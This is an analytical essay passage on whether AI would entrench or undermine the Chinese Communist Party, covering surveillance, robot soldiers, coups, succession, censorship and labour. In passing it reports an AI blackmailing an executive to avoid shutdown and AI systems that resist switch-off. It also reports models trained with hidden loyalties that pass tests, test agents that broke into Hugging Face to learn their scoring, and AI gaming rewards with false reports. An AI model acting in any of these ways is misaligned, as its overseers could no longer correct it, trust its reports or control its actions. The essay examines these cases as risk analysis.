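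Foreign governments would hear of AI trouble even later. Kroeber recalled that American disease-control staff once worked inside China's equivalent agency, and that losing this channel did great damage early in the COVID pandemic. He said the two governments had around 100 working-level dialogues in 2017, and the first Trump administration ended all of them. He doubts that a hotline like the Cold War's would be enough for AI, because that line connected a few people who controlled the weapons, while trouble with AI could start in many places and take unforeseen forms.

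### People and machines as bargaining partners

At the same panel, Senator Bernie Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, despite their differences, both knew that a nuclear war would be bad for their countries. His example points to a more basic reason to prefer the Party to an uncontrolled AI, which is that Chinese leaders are people. They grow old, have families and care what others think of them. Foreigners also have decades of experience with what Chinese leaders will trade.

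A machine might have none of this. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, said nobody knows how to reliably give a system the right goals, or how to tell whether it is about to turn against its makers. A system with a slightly wrong goal might resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving the goal. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI, told that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to reveal it.

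The example gives both sides some support, because blackmail is a kind of bargaining. The AI wanted something and named its terms. An AI with modest goals might accept a deal like the one percent bargain, with humans keeping the small share. But nobody could be confident of what the AI wanted, or that it would stay silent once it got it. Human rulers break promises too, but people have much more practice at judging when they will.

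Human motives also include revenge, pride and the wish to dominate. In the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant suggests that some people who worry about AI are partly moved by fear of enslavement under the Party, which they consider worse than extinction. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have no motive to subjugate them. A reader of Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei sees a 50 to 75 percent chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it, well above his 5 to 25 percent for AI catastrophe. Someone with those estimates could reasonably fear the Party more than the AI, even if the Party is easier to negotiate with.

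### Whether American control would be better

Whether a bargain with the Party is worth seeking also depends on the alternative. The replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussed how each country might share the wealth from AI, as well as the contrast in courts and elections. One defender of China expected the Party to share that wealth more evenly than the United States would, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich. Another reader answered that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in hard times he has put money into strategic industries rather than households. This reader also thought mass unemployment could push American politics towards redistribution within an election or two.

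A better argument for China, which several people made, is that its leaders may be content for foreigners to live differently, while Americans tend to regard their values as right for everyone. If so, an American superintelligence would be more likely to remake the whole world, though perhaps in a more attractive way. Someone replied that Americans have family ties to almost every country, which gives outsiders more reason to expect decent treatment from Americans.

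The thread's participants also disagreed about whether to judge a country or its current leaders. Critics said the Trump administration was already testing the limits on its power and would be eager to use superintelligence. Others said the administration will be gone in a few years. That is reassuring only if superintelligence arrives after it leaves, or if no president can use the technology to stay in power.

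Culture is a weak basis for choosing. One reader cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries. The gap between Asian and Western support for personal freedom disappeared after he accounted for education and access to knowledge, which should discourage appeals to "Asian values". But the study is little help in predicting what a superintelligence would do, because its instructions would come from a handful of officials or executives, not the public.

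When the thread began in 2025, the United States had the better case on safety because it had more independent testers, more researchers thinking about superintelligence, and employees who resigned in protest. But the person who started the other thread doubted that Washington was more likely than Beijing to shut down a popular and profitable project. One person who replied there attributed about two fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a greater risk of AI taking over, and the rest to a worse future if AI did not take over.

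As one reader put it, policy can more realistically change whether China gets advanced AI 6 to 12 months after the United States or only 3 to 6 months after. For most decisions, then, "America or China" is the wrong choice to consider. Either way, both countries would have advanced AI and would have to reach terms with each other.

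## The view that AI will keep regimes in power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make coups and uprisings impossible, but he discusses the idea only briefly. Others have developed it in more detail, mostly without a particular country in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an early version, "The Totalitarian Threat", as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered how AI could preserve a government's aims. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, surveys the whole subject. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about how AI could help somebody take power in the first place.

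Caplan and 80,000 Hours are mainly concerned with totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and live. Caplan counts Mao's China as totalitarian, but thinks it became merely authoritarian under Deng Xiaoping, who won the power struggle after Mao's death. He thinks ordinary authoritarian governments have always been fairly durable, because many let people live tolerably well and so have less to fear from comparison with freer countries. The Party today therefore starts from a stronger position than the regimes that worry him most.

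| How a regime ends | What AI would change | State of the technology in late 2026 | Must the AI reliably obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising | Software reads messages, recognises faces and ranks suspects | In use | No |
| Troops refuse orders | Robots replace soldiers and police | Armed drones exist, but no robot force could hold a city | Yes |
| Plot by insiders | Software checks on officials, then replaces them | Checks on records exist; replacing most officials needs advanced AI | Only to replace them |
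| Negotiated exit | Automated production pays for the state | Needs advanced AI | Mostly |
| Failed succession | AI enforces a dead leader's aims | Needs advanced AI | Yes, for generations |
| Defeat from abroad | A decisive advantage in war | Nobody has one | Yes |

Police can use a system for sorting suspects even if it makes many mistakes. A robot army has to be much more reliable, because one possible mistake is turning on its owner. Research on making AI obey would therefore help dictators as well as everyone else. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* starts from the idea that if AI reliably did what its operators wanted, states could become more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

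### Uprisings

To rise up, people have to learn that others share their anger, agree on a time and place, and turn out in large enough numbers that each feels fairly safe. Secret police try to stop this early, but until recently someone had to read the letters and listen to the tapes. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and more than 150,000 informers for 16 million people, but still could not follow everyone. Police can use a language model to search far more messages than any such force could read, track who talks to whom, and pick out likely organisers. They can then visit a few people at home instead of facing a crowd. In Xinjiang, software already searches the Party's tracking data for people to question.

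Finnveden and colleagues consider the most extreme version, in which an AI as capable as a person watches each human all the time. They estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $120 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the bill to $1.2 trillion a year, about 6 percent of China's economy. They think a dominant regime could manage with much less, since it would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or a rival organisation.

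Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they were already safe from the public. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their people starved. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

The Stasi's surveillance did not stop mass protest in East Germany in 1989. The Monday marches in Leipzig grew from several thousand people to a few hundred thousand in about a month, because the leadership decided not to shoot and Moscow would not send troops. That fits Caplan's view that these regimes fall when their leaders lose the will to hold on. If he is right, surveillance, the mechanism furthest along in 2026, protects against a danger that was already small.

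### Soldiers and police who refuse

In early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd fired on a crowd one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Forethought, like Amodei, regards soldiers' reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power that obedient robots would remove. This would matter even if an army were only partly automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. A ruler might likewise survive with a small force that was certain to obey.

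*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another forum post, compares autonomous weapons with the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they would feel less sympathy for the people they controlled. On one standard account, democracy spread because gunpowder made ordinary people important in war, and the post also suggests that robots and cheap smart weapons could reverse this. Readers objected to the historical account, and one pointed out that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy. The post's narrower point about disobedience does not depend on that account.

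Another reader objected that no number of robots could secure mines and factories against a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone, so a government would still need most people to accept its rule. Someone replied that the ruler's willingness might be what matters most. In the past, rulers considering a massacre had to worry that their troops would refuse to carry it out, and robots would remove that worry. Replacing troops with robots is still some way off. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves on to a target, but people still hold the trenches and patrol the streets.

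### Plots among insiders

Caplan thinks the real threat to a totalitarian regime is a sceptic who keeps quiet and rises through the party. The Soviet Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev as general secretary in 1985, and the Soviet Union dissolved six years later. Caplan thinks that the Politburo could have avoided this by considering only hardliners, and that brain scans or genetic tests might one day help a party screen out people like Gorbachev. An older version of the 80,000 Hours article makes a similar point about lie detectors.

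No lie detector yet works reliably on people who are trying to beat it, but software can already compare officials' declared income with what they own. Chinese researchers built a system called Zero Trust that searched government databases for signs of corruption. The South China Morning Post reported that by 2019 it had caught nearly 9,000 officials and that several local governments had switched it off. Officials evidently have reason to resist such monitoring and can sometimes do so.

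Whoever runs the monitoring also becomes a threat to the ruler. Stalin's heirs arrested Lavrenty Beria within four months of Stalin's death, partly because he controlled the security police. In the future that Forethought describes, a ruler could avoid this problem by using AI systems that obeyed only him to watch officials and later do their jobs. An official whom an AI could replace would have little to bargain with and no human staff to bring into a plot.

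### Workers and taxpayers whose consent matters less

Poland's communists agreed to talks with the opposition after two waves of strikes in 1988. Strikes work because a government needs what the strikers produce. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that governments now have a selfish reason to look after people, since happy and healthy workers produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the state's revenue, that reason would largely disappear. Forethought likens this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable to their citizens.

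The resource curse does not affect every country. Norway remained a democracy after finding large oil fields in 1969, which suggests that the source of revenue matters most where citizens already had little influence over the government, as in China. Personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of China's tax revenue, so the Party already depends little on what people pay directly. It depends far more on their labor in factories, ports and offices, which advanced AI and robots would replace.

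A regime with this kind of income could also pay every household a comfortable allowance and stop the payments to anyone who caused trouble. Caplan notes that totalitarian governments took control of the economy partly to make citizens depend on the state for their livelihood. That control kept productivity low, but automation might remove this drawback.

### Failed successions

In a preview of his chapter on the economics blog Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that technologically "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then undid much of their work. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng returned farming to private hands in all but name. Caplan thinks the new leaders could have kept either system going but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to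 it.

One solution would be a leader who does not age. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Both claims could be true, because the average dictator is much less secure than Stalin was.

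Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on life extension, and the main result, according to 80,000 Hours, was a yogurt drink. In 2019 he tried a more common way to keep power. He handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but remained chairman of the security council, a position the law had given him for life. Tokayev took over that post in January 2022.

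An AI with control of the army and police might have enforced the arrangement. To keep enforcing it over generations, the AI would need an accurate record of what the ruler wanted. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess how its drafters would have handled new circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead question the founders at length about difficult cases and then answer on their behalf. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in software, a copy of the ruler could answer such questions instead.

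Storing the record in many places would protect it from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year, independently of the others, and that the system restores every copy each year to match the majority. With three copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With five, this would happen about once in 100,000 years, and with eleven, about once in 2 billion. The calculation fails if one event, such as a war, can destroy all the copies at once.

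Even with an intact record, the AI might stop following it, because learning about a changing world might alter its aims. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting systems to a tested state, consulting an untouched original on important decisions, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. A very cautious regime could also halt progress in philosophy and technology, so that few new situations arose. They think it more likely than not that such methods would work, but they cannot rule out every source of change. They also assume that people will learn how to give AI the aims they intend, which nobody could guarantee in 2026.

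There is also a political difficulty, because the AI could overrule the ruler's heirs only if it commanded the police and army. The ruler would probably have to give it that command while he was alive, and it could then overrule him too.

### Defeat from abroad

A regime that had solved all these problems at home could still lose a war, as Nazi Germany did. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance" when it argues for stability over millions of years. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks a totalitarian regime would have to dominate at least a substantial part of the world before it could ruin humanity's whole future.

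Caplan adds that free countries weaken totalitarian ones by existing. Senior Soviet officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from others and may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk. Advanced AI might ease this dilemma, because a closed country that could automate its research would have less need for foreign ideas, though it would still need AI chips.

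The dilemma would disappear if there were no free countries left, which is why Caplan worries most about world government. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested in a 2006 article that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might lead to world government without democratic consent, because the country or bloc that made it could subjugate the others. Caplan answered that modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough to do so. This is the same disagreement as the one about decisive advantage, and so far the evidence supports Caplan, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

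### How AI could overthrow one government and entrench the next

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI would make it easier to seize power. The simplest is AI openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if his orders were illegal. Forethought expects the designers to face pressure to make the robots respect the law, but fears that a war or other crisis would rush that work.

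AI could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation loyal to him while ensuring that it passed every test. Each generation would do the same to its successor, and the army would eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears. According to Forethought, this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and hiding it in a major model would have taken so much work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

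The third danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. If it surpassed human experts at hacking and weapons design, they could take over other people's military robots or secretly build their own. Of the three dangers, this is the closest to present conditions, because AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. But Forethought stresses that all three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

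This could also happen in a democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That protection would weaken as machines replaced soldiers. An elected leader could also seize power without robot soldiers, by using AI officials to enforce laws selectively against opponents and carry out orders that human officials would refuse or leak. The new ruler could replace even the allies who helped him, and would then be harder to remove than the government he overthrew.

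Obedient machines could give Xi, who already commands the army, the loyalty he now tries to secure with purges. But a general, a security chief or an AI engineer could use the same technology against him, and Shih says the Party fears something like this. AI could therefore raise a regime's yearly risk of falling for some years, and then lower it for whoever ended up in power.

Taking power would also require less reliable AI than keeping it. Forethought points out that a conspirator might win with systems that only appeared loyal and later lose power to them. It recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that nobody control enough machines to stage a coup alone. Forethought designed these safeguards for democracies, but Politburo members who distrusted a colleague would have reason to want some of them too.

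### How likely the authors think this is

Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use it, and raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. His estimate depends much more on the number of independent countries. It falls to 0.1 percent if there are always at least as many as now, and rises to 25 percent if only one is left.

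An 80,000 Hours article first put the chance of a regime that lasts forever at about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10 percent chance that AI gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3 percent chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that such a regime can then entrench itself permanently. *David Althaus's Shortform*, a forum note by a researcher who has studied malevolent leaders, gave considerably higher odds, though for a regime that controls only a non-trivial part of humanity's future. The revised 80,000 Hours article gives a dictator who has the means and tries to entrench himself a 5 percent chance of success, and puts the overall risk over roughly the next century below 1 percent. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, puts the risk at "much less than 1%".

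These products are very sensitive to their inputs. Anyone persuaded by Forethought would find the original 3 percent low, because a democratic government or a company could develop the AI and then fall to a coup. Someone who put the three steps at 50, 10 and 5 percent would get 1 in 400.

Finnveden and colleagues ask whether such stability is feasible, but do not estimate how likely anyone is to bring it about. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, and think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years unless it met aliens. Forethought gives no figure for coups, but calls the risk of extreme harm significant if nobody acts and believes countermeasures could make it very low.

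All the numerical estimates concern tyrannies that last at least a thousand years or control much of humanity's future. None of them covers the chance that AI keeps the Party in power for another twenty years. That would take much less, perhaps only better surveillance, more money and a partly automated police force.

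## The view that AI will not secure regimes and may endanger them

Some scholars of censorship and authoritarian politics doubt that AI would help the Party even that much. They mainly argue that a ruler's software learns from what people say and do, and frightened people pretend. Other sceptics think AI would create new dangers for a ruler, such as agents he cannot punish and millions of people without work.

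### Frightened people and false data

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu held a rally in Bucharest to display his popular support. The crowd began to jeer during his speech, which was on live television. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. His secret police had informers all over the country, but informers could report only what people dared to say or do. People who dislike a regime pretend to support it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Each mistakes the others' pretence for real support, so nobody, including the ruler, knows how few people are loyal until some start to protest openly.

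Officials have their own reasons to lie. During the Great Leap Forward, they greatly exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. The state then took its share based on the reported figures, which left villagers with so little food that they starved.

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would rescue dictators from this problem, because software could make sense of all the information they collect in one place. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that it could make the problem worse. Suppose police train software on arrest records. The software sends officers to the groups they already distrust, the officers arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests seem to confirm the software's predictions. This happens in democracies too, but there the people affected can sue, protest or go to the newspapers. In an autocracy, officials may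 share the biases in the software and hear from nobody who disagrees, so the ruler sees a false consensus and misses the divisions beneath it.

Their essay contains little direct evidence about AI, and Farrell later described its arguments as "plausibility claims". He thought the political scientist Eddie Yang had since done the harder work of testing a similar idea.

### An experiment on censorship software

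In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that repression deprives censorship software of training examples. A model has to learn from dangerous posts to recognise them, and people in a heavily censored country write few. The paper first circulated as *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, adapting the name of an older dilemma about whether dictators could safely let in the internet.

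*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the test. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used for that purpose. The more censorship and repression there had been beforehand, the less accurate the model was. It did worst in political crises, when people suddenly wrote what they had been keeping to themselves. Giving the model more censored posts barely helped. Its accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors do not control.

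So the censors depend on free countries for honest examples. Yang's evidence suggests that totalitarian regimes would lose a source of information if no free countries remained, although Caplan thought they would be safer. Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute for honest domestic ones, because people abroad discuss different things in different words. Users inside China also keep inventing puns and euphemisms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

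Yang measured how well software censors posts, not whether a regime survives. His result may also be weaker for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, much of it uncensored, before they are given any Weibo posts. They probably start with much of the material that Yang had to add, though they would still struggle with code words that had just been invented.

### Ten million false alarms

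Even with honest data, a government would have trouble finding its enemies, because so few people plot against it. Suppose a country of one billion people has one plotter per 100,000, or 10,000 in all, and its software catches 99 percent of plotters but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 9,900 plotters and about 10 million innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 people flagged would be a plotter. If each investigation took 100 hours, investigating them all would occupy 500,000 police officers for a year.

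The police can shorten the list by raising the threshold score at which the software flags someone, but then they miss more plotters. The table shows this trade-off for the same software, assuming that plotters' scores and everyone else's form bell curves of equal width.

| Innocent people flagged | Number of false alarms | Plotters caught | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 9,900 | 100 |
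| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 9,400 | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 8,200 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,600 | 5,400 |

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a *Journal of Democracy* article, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in setting the threshold for flagging people as opponents. A low threshold angers innocent people and overloads the police, while a high one misses real opponents. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, no amount of processing power can remove this tradeoff.

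That claim is too strong, because better software would help the police miss fewer plotters and flag fewer innocent people. The police could also retest everyone on the list. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 9,800 plotters and 100,000 innocent people would remain. A third such test would leave about 9,700 plotters and 1,000 innocent people.

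In practice, the tests would often make the same mistakes because they would rely on the same phone records and camera footage. Every test would flag a plumber who visits three dissidents in a week to fix their sinks. No test can find evidence that does not exist, and a colonel who has told nobody about his plans may behave exactly like a loyal one. The police could not be sure that their software caught 99 percent of plotters, since they would not know how many it had missed.

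The dilemma also matters less to a government that doesn't mind punishing the innocent. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan said Chinese officials tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a single threat. The camps in Xinjiang held about one in twelve Uyghurs. Pan thinks the public turns against such methods only when they disrupt many people's lives, or when benefits such as less street crime no longer seem worth it. Her colleague Molly Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might provoke less anger and so last longer.

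### Whiplash and bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian think China has already shown what happens when a government sets its threshold too low. During the COVID pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. A red code could confine someone at home, often with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to delete. On 7 December Beijing lifted most restrictions, but police later detained some protesters.

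They call this pattern "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on stability, so they tighten controls too far. Anger builds, and Beijing suddenly loosens the controls. But the health codes are weak evidence about AI, because they relied largely on simple rules about where people had been and whether they had tested positive. A more infectious variant had also made the lockdowns ruinously expensive. The Party survived, perhaps partly because it could reverse an unpopular policy in days and still arrest the people who had complained.

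Their "panopticon bluff" is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. If people believe that AI sees everything, they censor themselves, and the government gets more obedience than its cameras could enforce. The danger for the government is that people may lose their fear all at once if they see the system fail.

Iran is their main example. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who were not covering their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The cameras did not prevent this uprising, but the regime survived it because enough men were willing to shoot protesters. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Robot soldiers would make it easier to guarantee that orders to fire are carried out.

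### What more capable AI might solve

The best reply to the sceptics is that advanced AI could learn about the public without relying on posts or officials. Roberts pointed out that a government could use machines to gather information instead of people with their own incentives. Cameras, for example, don't have an official's incentive to protect a career. AI could also study what people do when they aren't performing for an audience, including what they buy, whom they visit and what they ask a chatbot. Leaving a phone at home to avoid this would itself attract attention in China, where people use phones to pay for nearly everything.

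AI surveillance could solve much of the problem of officials who lie to their superiors, but it would help less with predicting revolts. Many of the people who booed Ceaușescu probably did not know that morning that they would, and joined in because others had started. A perfect record of everyone's opinions would show how angry people were, but it might not show what would set off a revolt.

A ruler would also have to want the truth. Pan was using DeepSeek's chatbot to plan a trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong, and the software deleted the whole exchange, including the ticket prices. Roberts found that the chatbot refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and answered others incorrectly. The Party could build an uncensored model for its own use, since its chatbot rules cover only those offered to the public. But whoever presented that model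 to Xi might adjust it first, in case it showed that his policies were failing.

A ruler can also be badly misinformed and stay in power. Another of Farrell's readers observed that the Party had not needed especially good information about public opinion in 1960, 1979 or 1989, and cited the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who attribute the Party's endurance to the revolution and civil war that bound its leaders and army together. The Party survived the famine that its officials' false harvest reports had made worse. Bad data may therefore be far more dangerous to the public than to the regime.

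### Dependence on whoever runs the AI

The sceptics' other arguments mostly concern more capable AI. Sceptics cannot simply add these to the arguments about bad data, because software too crude to identify people plotting against the regime is unlikely to plot against it.

A ruler who relies on AI also relies on the people who run it. They could use it in a coup, which Shih says the Party already fears, or influence him more quietly. Xi now chooses among options that his staff put in a briefing book. If AI sorted the reports and wrote the options, whoever adjusted the system could steer his decisions without his noticing. The officials in Henan did something cruder when they used a national health system to solve a local political problem. Since 2022 the internet regulator has made large platforms file details of their recommendation software, so Beijing can see some of the settings. That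 gives Beijing more control over the companies, but also gives the regulator's staff more power.

Most other authoritarian governments would get their AI from China or the United States, and Pan noted that either country could cut off their access. Open-weight models reduce this danger, but a regime's opponents can also use them and remove the built-in censorship. Roberts suggested that a few activists could use AI to search government documents for evidence of corruption. That work used to require an organisation, which the Party would probably have shut down.

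### Agents that nobody can jail

Dictators control their subordinates with promotions and the threat of prison. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that neither law nor state power can do much to control autonomous AI, because sanctions have no effect on it. He thinks authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies, much as neither can stop polluted air at the border.

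But people manage horses with fences and training, and the Party can likewise switch off a computer, retrain a model or imprison the engineers responsible. Veitch's argument is persuasive only if those other controls also fail.

In July 2026 some of them failed at OpenAI. While the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the agents.

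The incident shows that a leading developer did not fully control its agents, although they did not try to seize power and OpenAI was deliberately testing their ability to attack computers. There is no evidence that Chinese developers know how to do better. The incident also suggests that AI might not solve the ruler's information problem. A system that the Party rewarded for reporting stability could learn to write reports that earned the reward whether or not they were true, as officials once reported grain that did not exist. If such systems also commanded the police, the Party would no longer depend on people who might disobey, but it would depend on machines that it did not understand and could not deter with threats.

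### Growth in exchange for obedience

Unemployment is the danger that most visibly worries Beijing. Lawfare describes a tacit bargain in which Chinese citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. AI could break that bargain if it made companies richer but left many people without work. In June 2026, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 who wanted a job could not find one. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Eswar Prasad, who expects AI to raise productivity but thinks it could severely disrupt employment and harm social stability.

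Driverless taxis in Wuhan caused a brief uproar online. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him the episode had made officials take job losses seriously. He had also heard that drivers were organising a strike, which might explain why such a short controversy had so much effect.

Courts have since ruled for several workers whom AI replaced. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, who checked the answers of AI models and filtered out illegal content for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,600). When AI took over his work, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets a company end a contract after a "major change" in objective circumstances, such as a relocation or merger.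 An appeal court ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was not such a change and the pay cut was unreasonable. A Beijing arbitration panel had earlier reached a similar decision about a worker who collected map data.

Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that a Guangzhou court ordered a technology company to pay a graphic designer 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already given him, for a total of about $11,000. A company that expects to save a salary every year can easily afford to pay that once, so the ruling makes replacing people more expensive without preventing it. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, doubts that the state has the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

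The central government has gone further than the courts. In guidelines issued on 23 October 2026, the State Council told local governments to be careful about how widely and quickly they introduce AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, says no body with that much authority had called so clearly for slower adoption before, though the policy still favours spreading AI through the economy. According to Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, the State Council also called for job-risk assessments of high-impact AI projects and asked employers to give affected workers advance notice.

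The Party has survived mass layoffs before. Around the turn of the century, state-owned companies laid off more than 20 million workers, some of whom blocked roads and surrounded government offices. But the economy was growing fast, and private companies created millions of new jobs. If AI could also do most of the jobs that growth creates, growth would not help the unemployed in the same way.

Allowances funded by AI might keep people obedient, but the layoffs could come years before the money. During those years the Party would still need the labour of the people who had kept their jobs, and those workers could strike.

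## Whether promises can hold while AI shifts the balance of power

The Party, like an American government, might sincerely agree to share the benefits of AI and still have good reason to break the agreement once it was far ahead. Political scientists have studied promises like this for decades, mostly to explain why wars happen. Their main theory does not depend on whether the government making the promise is honest or democratic.

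### Why a deal normally beats war

The standard account comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is wasteful, so two countries would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome fighting would produce. Suppose two people have to divide $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

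Bargaining still works when one person is much stronger. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning would get $70 on average from a fight, so they would accept $75, and the weaker person would be glad to keep $25. Deals are unequal but still possible when one side has a large, stable advantage. The weaker person gets nothing only if the stronger one is certain to win and can fight at no cost, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner fears.

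Fearon gives three reasons why governments might still fail to reach a deal. One is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had a better idea of its own chances but could not prove them without revealing how it planned to win. It went to war the next year. Governments with unreleased AI models would have a similar problem, since a country that demonstrated its best hacking system would help its rival fix the flaws that system exploits.

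Another possible reason is that some things, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon doubts that this matters much, because governments can pay compensation or draw lots. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) agrees that a lottery with the same odds as a war would be better for both sides, but adds that the loser could still start the war. He therefore treats indivisible prizes as a case of the commitment problem, Fearon's remaining reason.

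A declining country may attack while it still has a good chance of winning if its rising rival will later be free to break its promises. Fearon stresses that the declining country attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, and need not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected Russia to use its new strength in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

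Countries often keep promises because cheating would spoil the next deal. This incentive doesn't protect a country that a single betrayal could eliminate. Better knowledge of the other side's aims does not always help either. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's ambitions for most of the 1930s and made concessions, then went to war once it was surer of them. Learning the Party's exact aims would make a bargain easier only if other countries could accept them.

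### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, share a prize worth 100 over the next few years and 900 after that. Today they are equally strong. If A attacked now, it would have an even chance of winning the whole 1,000 and would lose 10 from fighting, win or lose, so attacking would be worth 490 on average.

But B is about to finish building advanced AI, which would leave A with only a 5 percent chance of winning. Fighting for the later 900 would then be worth 35 to A (5 percent of 900, less 10), so B would need to offer only 35 to avoid a war. Even if B gives A the entire 100 now, peace is worth at most 135 to A, so A attacks.

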